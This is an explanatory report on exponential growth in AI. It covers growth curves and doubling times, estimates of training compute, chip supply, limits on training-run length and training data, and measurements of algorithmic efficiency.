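# Exponential trends in AI progress, and why forecasters have expected them to end too soon

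## What an exponential trend is and how it differs from other growth

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that people do with their minds, such as translating text, writing software or proving theorems. Most current systems learn this work from large amounts of data. Researchers track the systems' inputs and outputs, such as computing power, training text, test scores and money. Several of these quantities have grown exponentially, meaning that they have multiplied by a roughly constant factor each year. Exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite world, but forecasters have often predicted its end years too early. Others have promised machines that did not arrive. This report covers which quantities in AI have grown exponentially and why people have expected them to stop.

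In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "fast", but growth that is exponential in the mathematical sense can be slow. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double.

### Four kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each equal period. If it starts at y₀ and gains c a year, its value after t years is

y(t) = y₀ + c × t

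A quantity growing linearly that starts at 1 and gains 1 a year reaches 11 after ten years. On an ordinary graph, this growth is a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Linear growth flattens on this scale because the gain of 1 doubles the quantity in the first year but increases it by only a tenth in the tenth year.

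Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in each equal period. With a yearly factor g,

y(t) = y₀ × g^t

An exponential trend gets steeper and steeper on an ordinary graph, but on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line whose slope gives the rate of growth. Nearly every chart of such a trend in AI therefore has a logarithmic vertical axis.

The Oxford researcher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts both kinds of growth into a single equation, which also covers growth faster than exponential:

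rate of change of y = k × y^p

Suppose a quantity's yearly gain is proportional to its size raised to the power p. When p is 0, the quantity gains the same amount each year and growth is linear. When p is 1, the gain is proportional to the quantity's size and growth is exponential. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential; if p is one half, for example, the quantity grows with the square of time. When p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the line curves upwards on a logarithmic scale.

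When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Ord describes a toy model of this kind that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Machines do the research that makes machines faster, so the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Nobody expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and much faster-than-exponential growth doesn't reach it in finite time even in theory. A quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on will eventually overtake every exponential but still be finite on any date. Ord argues that this milder kind of growth is more likely if AI systems come to improve their successors, because each round of improvement needs some minimum time. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, an essay on the length of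 tasks that AI systems can complete, finds faster-than-exponential growth plausible for that measure too, though its author is openly unsure.

An S-curve starts out almost exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Its standard form, the logistic equation, goes back to Pierre Verhulst, who published it in 1845 to describe populations. In the notation used above, and with K for the ceiling, the version in Lumen Learning's *Population Growth and Carrying Capacity* reads

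rate of change of y = k × y × (1 − y/K)

and its solution is

y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × e^(−kt))

While y is tiny beside K, the bracket in the first formula is close to 1, so the formula is nearly the same as the equation for exponential growth. As y approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The curve stops steepening at its inflection point, K/2, where, as the textbook publisher OpenStax explains, the levelling off starts. On a logarithmic scale, the curve begins as a straight line, then bends over and ends flat. This bend begins well before the inflection point, and by K/2 the percentage rate of growth has already fallen to half of what it was at the start.

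### From a yearly factor to a doubling time

Some sources give the speed of an exponential trend as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. The conversion takes one line. If a quantity grows g times a year, its doubling time in months is

T = 12 × log 2 / log g

A quantity that grows 5 times a year doubles about every 5.2 months, since log 2 is 0.301, log 5 is 0.699, and the doubling time T is 12 × 0.301/0.699. Growth of 4 times a year means doubling every 6 months, and growth of 10 times a year means doubling every 3.6 months. The formula g = 2^(12/T) converts a doubling time of T months into a yearly growth factor g.

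Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 6 months grows 1,024-fold, while one that doubles every 5.2 months grows about 3,000-fold. The "rule of 72", which estimates doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate, works for interest rates but fails at the speeds common in AI. A quantity that grows fivefold in a year increases by 400%, so the rule gives a doubling time of 2.2 months, less than half the correct figure of about 5.2 months.

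The epidemiologist Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends counting doublings. If cases of a disease have gone from 500 to 1,000 in a week, 8,000 is only three doublings away, or three weeks at the same growth rate, though it looks further. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000. Kucharski also describes a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. The stadium is full after about 46 minutes. Six minutes before that, the water takes up less than 2% of it, so someone judging by eye would not expect a flood.

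### Two curves with the same beginning

Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. A second starts at 1 with the same growth constant but follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000. A third follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
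| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | about 512,000 |

In year 5 the exponential and the lower S-curve differ by 3%, and in year 7 by 11%. Few quantities in AI are measured precisely enough to detect a difference of that size. By year 10 the lower S-curve has just passed its inflection point and the gap is a factor of two, while the S-curve with the higher ceiling still has no visible bend. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold postpones the bend by ten years, since ten doublings make a factor of about 1,000. So a forecaster may be right that a trend has a ceiling and still not know in which decade it will matter.

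Fitting an S-curve to early data may not reveal its ceiling. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (Cook, 2025) tested this by simulation under generous assumptions. Cook took a perfect S-curve with its ceiling at 1 and its inflection point at time 0, drew 16 points from it at random times, added small random errors, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software found no solution when the points ran from time −5 to time −2, or when they ran up to the inflection point. It returned an answer only when they reached time 2, where the curve has covered 88% of the climb, and its estimates of the ceiling then ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to time 3, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

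Cook's errors were large relative to the earliest part of the curve, which partly explains the failure, but more data would not have fixed it. A reader who replied to Cook repeated the exercise with a different statistical method and 10,000 points from the left-hand end of the curve. This gave a precise estimate of the growth rate but left the ceiling and the date of the inflection point very uncertain, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection point produces almost the same early curve, as the table shows. S-curves often fit past real-world data impressively, but *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that they tend to predict the future of a time series poorly unless the data already run from before the inflection point to after it.

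This argument has a limit, because a long and accurate record on a logarithmic scale can be used to detect that growth has begun to slow, though not to predict beforehand when it will. *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots an S-curve up to its inflection point beside an exponential chosen to match it, and the two always differ by less than 2% of the ceiling. But the matching exponential has a lower growth rate than the S-curve had at its start, so the two lines separate at the left-hand end on a logarithmic scale.

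That information has to come from something other than the growth data. A Lumen Learning textbook exercise starts with a forest that has 150 woodpeckers one year and about 175 the next, and it sets the ceiling at 400 birds based on the size of the forest, not the two counts. For AI, the equivalent would be a well-founded estimate of the electricity, chips or text available. Without such an estimate, a person who draws an S-curve through AI data is guessing the ceiling. A person who extends the straight line indefinitely is also guessing, because early data support the absence of a ceiling no more than a ceiling at any particular height.

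### How developers train and test a model

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are very long formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A trained network is called a model. A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, works with text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes the changes, and moves on through the text. Repeating this over enough tokens makes the model good at continuing text, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks.

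A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its training run. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* counts additions and multiplications separately, counts each operation once whatever its numerical precision, and uses the operations the hardware actually performed instead of its theoretical peak. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. By that rule, a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

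Researchers test what a finished model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and reporting the share it solves. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer use it to tell which models are better.

A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100. If a model's error rate halves every year, its score might go from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5% and 93.75%, and progress seems to slow on a chart of scores. Over the same period, the number of tasks it attempts per failure grows exponentially, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16. Ord gives the example of chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating of players. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating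 a given opponent. Ord doubts that anyone can say in general which scale is the natural one.

### Inputs, capability and effects

People use "AI progress" to mean at least three things. Inputs are the training compute, data, money and researchers' work that developers put in. Measured capability is what models can do on a test, reported as a benchmark score, an index that combines many scores, or the length of the tasks a model can finish. Effects are what happens once people use the models, such as revenue, hours of work saved, and jobs gained or lost.

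A claim of exponential growth is easiest to defend when the quantity has a natural unit and a true zero, as FLOP and dollars do. A capability score usually has neither, so a claim that capability has grown exponentially is incomplete unless it includes the scale used.

Exponential growth in one quantity need not produce exponential growth in another. If a model gains the same number of points each time its developer multiplies training compute by ten, exponential growth in compute yields only linear growth in the score. Steady improvement in capability can also have uneven effects. If a job has ten steps and one mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job correctly in 35% of attempts, and few customers would pay for that. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 90% of attempts, which may be enough to make the product saleable. Revenue can also lag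 far behind capability, because firms take time to reorganise their work around a new tool.

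## Growth in training compute and training data

Training compute has the longest record of exponential growth of any input to AI. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so researchers estimate it from other details. Their estimates of how fast training compute is growing have changed considerably since 2018.

### How researchers estimate training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) used two methods, and AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, shows how both work. One method counts operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process an image. Each step is two operations, learning from an image takes about three times as much work as classifying it, and training went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

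0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The other method starts from the chips. AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days (about 475,000 seconds) on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. Chips rarely reach their peak, so OpenAI assumed that they ran at a third of it:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,000 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The two methods often agree well when a paper gives enough detail to use both, but OpenAI aimed only for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, or a factor of ten for systems built before 2012. Errors of this size would make a comparison between two similar models unreliable, but they have little effect on a long trend. OpenAI found that compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and the largest systems of 2017. If the figure at one end of that range is wrong by a factor of three, the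 estimated doubling time changes by less than a tenth.

### From a 3.4-month to a 5.2-month doubling time

OpenAI's analysis of 15 systems found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 on, or grew more than tenfold a year. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. Before 2012, training compute had roughly followed Moore's law.

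The 3.4-month doubling time didn't last. The largest system of 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, came out 31 months later and used only about 1.5 times as much compute. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant a roughly 550-fold increase. AlphaGo Zero was also an odd endpoint for the trend, because most of its compute went into simulating games to learn from.

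*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gave a steadier picture by using a larger dataset. It covered 123 milestone systems and fitted separate trends to different periods and system sizes.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all sizes | 21.3 months | 1.5 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72 of ordinary size | 5.7 months | 4.3 |
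| Late 2015 to 2022 | 16 very large | 9.9 months | 2.3 |

The very large models came from companies with big budgets. They initially used about a hundred times as much training compute as other models of their day, and their compute then appeared to grow more slowly. Sevilla and colleagues chose the models in this group by intuition, checked the choice afterwards with a statistical rule, and warned that the slower growth might be noise. Other researchers were more willing to expect an end to rapid growth, and Lohn and Musser concluded in 2022 that a slowdown might already have begun.

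GPT-3 (May 2020) took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If training compute had doubled every 9.9 months from then on, it would have reached about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Doubling every 5.7 months would have brought it to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the usual estimate for GPT-4. The apparent slowdown among the largest models was either noise or temporary.

That estimate comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models. Its analysis of data up to May 2024 found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Growth among the ten largest models at any given time had been faster, but it slowed to 4.2 times a year around 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes two Go programs from one company, AlphaGo Zero and a sister program. Including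 them lowers it to 3.3, which reduces the projected growth over five years by a factor of more than three.

From 2017, the compute used to train language models grew more than ninefold a year, because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. They caught up around the time of GPT-3, and after that the training compute of the largest language models grew about fivefold a year.

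Epoch AI also checked whether a simple extrapolation from GPT-3 would have predicted the training compute of later models. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release date, and GPT-4 is estimated to have used 2 × 10^25. For Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, it gives 4 to 8 × 10^25, and the estimate is 5 × 10^25. The growth rate came from data that included both models, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone using only data from before GPT-3 would have found growth of anywhere from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on which models they counted. The highest of those rates predicts almost nine times as much compute for GPT-4 as the lowest, although the estimate for GPT-4 does lie between the two predictions.

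Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of language models that ranked among the five largest has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase over that time is about 10,000-fold. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 4 to 6 times a year. This difference compounds, so over five years the high end produces more than seven times as much growth as the low end.

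### More money, more chips and longer runs

Compute can grow because developers spend more or because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The product, 5.2, is close to the measured growth in compute. The match is partly luck, because the figure for chips covers only the years since 2023. Chips also improve in bursts. Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips.

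On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute. If budgets had stayed fixed, technical progress alone would have increased compute per training run by about half each year, doubling it every 1.7 years, which is not far from the pace before 2010. The trend since then therefore mostly reflects how fast companies have been willing to raise their budgets.

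Growth in training compute can also be divided into growth in the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, their speed by 1.41 and the training time by 1.53. Multiplied together, these give annual compute growth of 3.6 times, somewhat below the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly for those models, because it doesn't have all three numbers for every model. On these estimates, additional chips contributed about 40% of the growth, longer runs a third, and faster chips the rest.

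The number of chips used in the largest training runs with published details has risen sharply since 2016. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that a Google project used 800 graphics chips that year. In 2024, Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 much faster chips. OpenAI spread the training of GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025, over several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute, according to remarks by Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, collected in *GPT 4.5*.

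### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Longer training runs are the easiest of these sources of growth to exhaust. Epoch AI estimates from data on 38 models that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. The drawback of a longer run is that chips and training methods improve while it is under way. A developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones and train for less time.

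A short calculation finds the best compromise. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35 times, so each year of delay makes a day of training 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as productive. If the run lasts d years and ends on a fixed date, its value is proportional to

d × 4.05^(−d)

The first term rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier. Their product is greatest when d = 1/ln 4.05, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches the institute's central estimate. The 90% confidence interval for the institute's estimate is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

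Nine months is a soft limit. By the same formula, a run of six months or a year is only about 6% less valuable than the best one, while an 18-month run is 30% less valuable. The benefit of extending a run therefore becomes small well before nine months, and developers have no strong reason to stop exactly then. The formula also assumes that developers can't switch to better chips or methods during a run, which is only partly true.

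If the length of training runs keeps growing 1.4 times a year, it will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year (5/1.4) instead of 5, doubling every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2. To keep the old pace, developers would have to add chips faster than they do now.

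### Can a training run outgrow the world's supply of chips?

Chip makers are also increasing supply exponentially, but more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

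If the computing used by the largest training run grows fivefold each year and the total supply of AI computing grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. That share can't exceed 100%, and when it would reach that limit depends on the starting share.

A training run can draw on the whole installed stock of AI chips, meaning all the chips sold so far that are still running, and not just the past year's sales. When sales grow steadily at 2.5 times a year, the stock grows at the same rate, and the past year's sales make up 60% of all chips sold so far. Comparing a run with those sales instead of the stock would therefore make its share look about 1.7 times as large as it really is. The stock grew faster in 2025, when it tripled, because there had been so few AI chips before 2023.

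The stock of AI chips is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install. The stock tripled that year, so about 9 million were running mid-year. At 40% of their peak speed, 9 million H100s perform about 1.1 × 10^29 operations in a year. The largest training run with a public estimate, for the model Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 0.4% of a year's worth of the world's AI computing.

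The table extends this share, assuming that the stock grows 2.5 times a year.

| Middle of year | Share if runs grow 5 times a year | Share if runs grow 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2027 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 2029 | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 2031 | 26% | 6.7% |
| 2032 | 51% | 11% |
| 2033 | 102% | 17% |

A single training run would need every AI chip in the world for a full year by 2033 if training compute grows fivefold each year, or by 2037 if it grows fourfold. The starting estimate of a single run's share of the world's AI chips is rough, but an error of a factor of two would move the 2033 date by only one year.

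The practical limit comes earlier, because no company has all the chips or can use all of its own for one run. Suppose a developer controls a fifth of the world's AI computing and devotes a third of that to a single run for nine months. The run would use 5% of a year's worldwide total. Training compute would reach that level in early 2029 if it grew 5 times a year, and in late 2030 if it grew 4 times a year.

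Even these assumptions are generous to the developer. OpenAI had between 10% and 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company used about half of its compute in 2025 to run its products for customers. In 2024, most of its research compute went into experiments rather than the final training of models.

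Developers can postpone the limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and the leading ones are doing so. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and Anthropic had about 1.2 million. Anthropic's spending on compute has since grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

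AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world total for only a few years. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can't grow faster than the total, and keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the industry's investment every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

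An older Epoch AI analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, found that the computing power in use at any moment for the largest runs grew about 2.4 times a year, almost exactly as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Training compute grew faster than this because runs also got longer. The share of chips in a leading run could therefore stay almost constant as long as runs kept getting longer. Once they stop getting longer, training compute can outgrow the chip supply only if leading runs use a rising share of the world's chips.

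Construction plans give an early indication of how much compute developers expect to need. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of about 5 million H100s in January 2028. The largest site Epoch AI lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, is due to have the equivalent of 3.7 million, which is below the trend but more than double the capacity of the largest site in November 2026. A shortfall at a single site matters less now that developers can train one model across several sites.

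### GPT-5 and the missing figures for 2026

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training if it had followed that pattern. Some observers took its smaller size as a sign that scaling had ended.

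Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a different explanation. Developers first train a model on text (pre-training), then train it further to make it an assistant (post-training). Until 2024, pre-training typically used about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn during post-training to work through intermediate steps before they answer. With the new methods, a developer could cut pre-training compute to about a tenth and get the same performance by doing more post-training.

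In the institute's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one that uses the new methods with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training tasks and time, and the company was under pressure from competitors.

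On this account, the drop was a one-off, because post-training could grow very fast only by starting small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it began at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months. After that, any further increase in post-training would mean a larger total for training compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute also kept rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company did not need less compute overall.

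The trend in training compute follows the largest models, which are not always the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 had, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have meant a more than fiftyfold increase. The largest models kept to the trend, but some of them, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. Growth in the largest training runs is therefore not a measure of growth in the compute behind the systems people use.

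Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of training compute for it or for the other leading closed models of that year, whose developers do not disclose the details. In May 2026 Epoch AI said it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025. An Epoch AI research summary updated in or after July 2026 (it links to polling data from that month) still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though parts of the summary are out of date.

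If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would reach about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. A training run of that size would take about 950,000 H100s working for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre owned by xAI's parent company, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s by November. Such a run was possible by late 2026, but nobody outside the companies knows whether one took place. Fivefold annual growth is well supported up to early 2025, but since then it has been closer to an assumption.

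### How much text goes into a training run

A larger model needs more text to learn from. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 3 × 10^23 FLOP, must have trained on roughly

3 × 10^23 / (6 × 175 × 10^9) ≈ 290 billion tokens

and OpenAI reported 300 billion. Four years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion. That is a 50-fold increase between May 2020 and July 2024, or about 2.6 times a year, with a doubling time of nine months.

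The number of parameters grew only 2.3-fold between the two models. Nearly all of the additional compute went into processing more text, so a shortage of text could also limit the growth of compute. A developer with plenty of chips but no new text can still build a larger network, but gains less from it.

Published dataset sizes have grown unevenly since then. In 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens, no more than Meta had used the year before, while Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3. In early 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. Growth of 2.6 times a year from Llama 3.1 would have brought the total to about 70 trillion tokens by then. The developers of all these models let anyone download the trained parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the size of their datasets, so the largest datasets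 may have kept growing at the earlier pace.

### The forecast that text would run out

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text people have written. They forecast that developers would probably run out of high-quality text, such as books, news articles, scientific papers and carefully filtered web pages, before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

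In 2024, Epoch revised its forecast of when developers would run out of training text. By then, other researchers had found that filtered web pages could train a model about as well as hand-picked sources, and that a model could go through the same text several times before the benefit faded. Both findings increased the usable supply. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives Epoch's newer estimate as about 300 trillion tokens, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032.

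Such dates follow from a rough calculation. The stock of 300 trillion tokens is 20 times as large as Llama 3.1's dataset. If datasets kept growing 2.6 times a year from July 2024, the largest would reach that size in about 3.1 years, in late summer 2027. If they grew only as fast as the square root of compute, or about 2.2 times a year, they would reach it in 3.7 years, in spring 2028. Doubling the stock would delay the limit by only about nine months at the faster rate.

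The date forecast in 2022 was too early. At the start of 2026 developers were still assembling datasets of tens of trillions of tokens, and a lack of text had not stopped them from improving their models. Villalobos and colleagues extrapolated demand reasonably well but underestimated supply, because they treated the definition of usable text as fixed while developers were learning to use more of it. It is too soon to judge the 2024 forecast, because the period it covers has only just begun. The largest published dataset mentioned above, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, is 12% of the estimated stock.

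Concern about a data shortage had some basis, because only some of the available text is of the highest quality. Epoch AI still listed the supply of good pre-training data as a possible obstacle to larger training runs in its 2025 analysis of GPT-5. Developers have also changed what they train on, which reduces their dependence on newly written human text.

One substitute for human-written text is synthetic data, which is text generated by a model. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write mathematics problems and computer code for Qwen3 and to extract text from scanned documents. Moonshot AI had a model rephrase existing texts so that Kimi K2 could learn the same facts from several wordings. Synthetic data works best where software can check the result, as with a calculation or a program. Without such a check, a model's mistakes can end up in the next model's training data.

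Synthetic data also makes training compute harder to measure. If a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from compute that doesn't appear in its own total. Epoch AI asks whether the compute used to train the larger model should count too, and there is no agreed answer. Counting it would raise the totals for some recent small models considerably.

The other substitute is reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models. Developers give the model tasks whose results software can check, such as fixing a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because the model produces the text it learns from, the amount of text depends on the available compute rather than on how much people have written.

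Developers instead need a supply of tasks, each with an environment to work in and a reliable way to check the answer. A model learns nothing from a task that is too easy or one that it never solves, so developers must keep making harder tasks as their models improve. People have to design many of these tasks, and Epoch AI suggests that how quickly they can build them already limits how fast this kind of training can grow. Nobody has a count of the possible tasks comparable to the estimate of 300 trillion tokens of text, so it is harder to forecast when, or whether, tasks will run out.

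## Growth in algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms can improve a model without more chips or more text. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to train a model to the same level of performance. Researchers measure this growth by comparing the training compute of models that reach the same level, such as a benchmark score, in different years. If a score that took 9 × 10^23 FLOP one year takes 3 × 10^23 the next, efficiency has tripled.

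Gains in algorithmic efficiency include anything that lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, such as better training text as well as better algorithms. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from data.

### Estimates from 1.7 to 20 times a year

The best-known early measurement is Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They used AlexNet's accuracy as their fixed level. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They trained later networks until each matched that accuracy, and counted the operations this took. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it needed 44 times less compute. The compute required had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a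 year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the seven years between the two networks.

AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The pace also varied between tasks. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years.

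For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead of retraining. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a known size, amount of training text and prediction error on standard test texts. Their starting point was a scaling law, a measured formula that relates a model's prediction error to its compute, size and data. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, it reads

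error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model could remove, and the other two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. Ho and colleagues treated each parameter and each token as worth more every year, as if later developers had larger networks and more text than they did, and estimated the yearly increase that best fitted the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every 8 months, so efficiency had nearly tripled each year.

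Low prediction error is only a means to an end, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured efficiency by what models can do. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Among models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, the score rose by 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of training compute rose by 1. The best models of later years scored higher than their compute alone would predict, and this surplus grew by 0.297 points a year. Converted into compute, the surplus gives a yearly efficiency gain of

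e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The 0.168 figure is the weak point because it comes from only twelve models in three families. The data from one family alone give a gain of 4 times a year, and those from another give 20 times a year.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, produced a higher estimate in 2025. He picked a capability level, found models that reached it with less and less compute, and drew a line through them. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 survey of these estimates, his median result was 16-fold a year and his overall guess was 20-fold.

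| Study | Level held fixed | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error on text | about 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score combined from 38 benchmarks | about 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Capability that earlier models had reached | 16 to 20 | 2 to 200 |

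Trend lines fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

The statistical studies have a different problem. The 2024 study assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Epoch AI's own recalculation with newer data kept the central estimate of 3 but widened the range to between 1.5 and 64.

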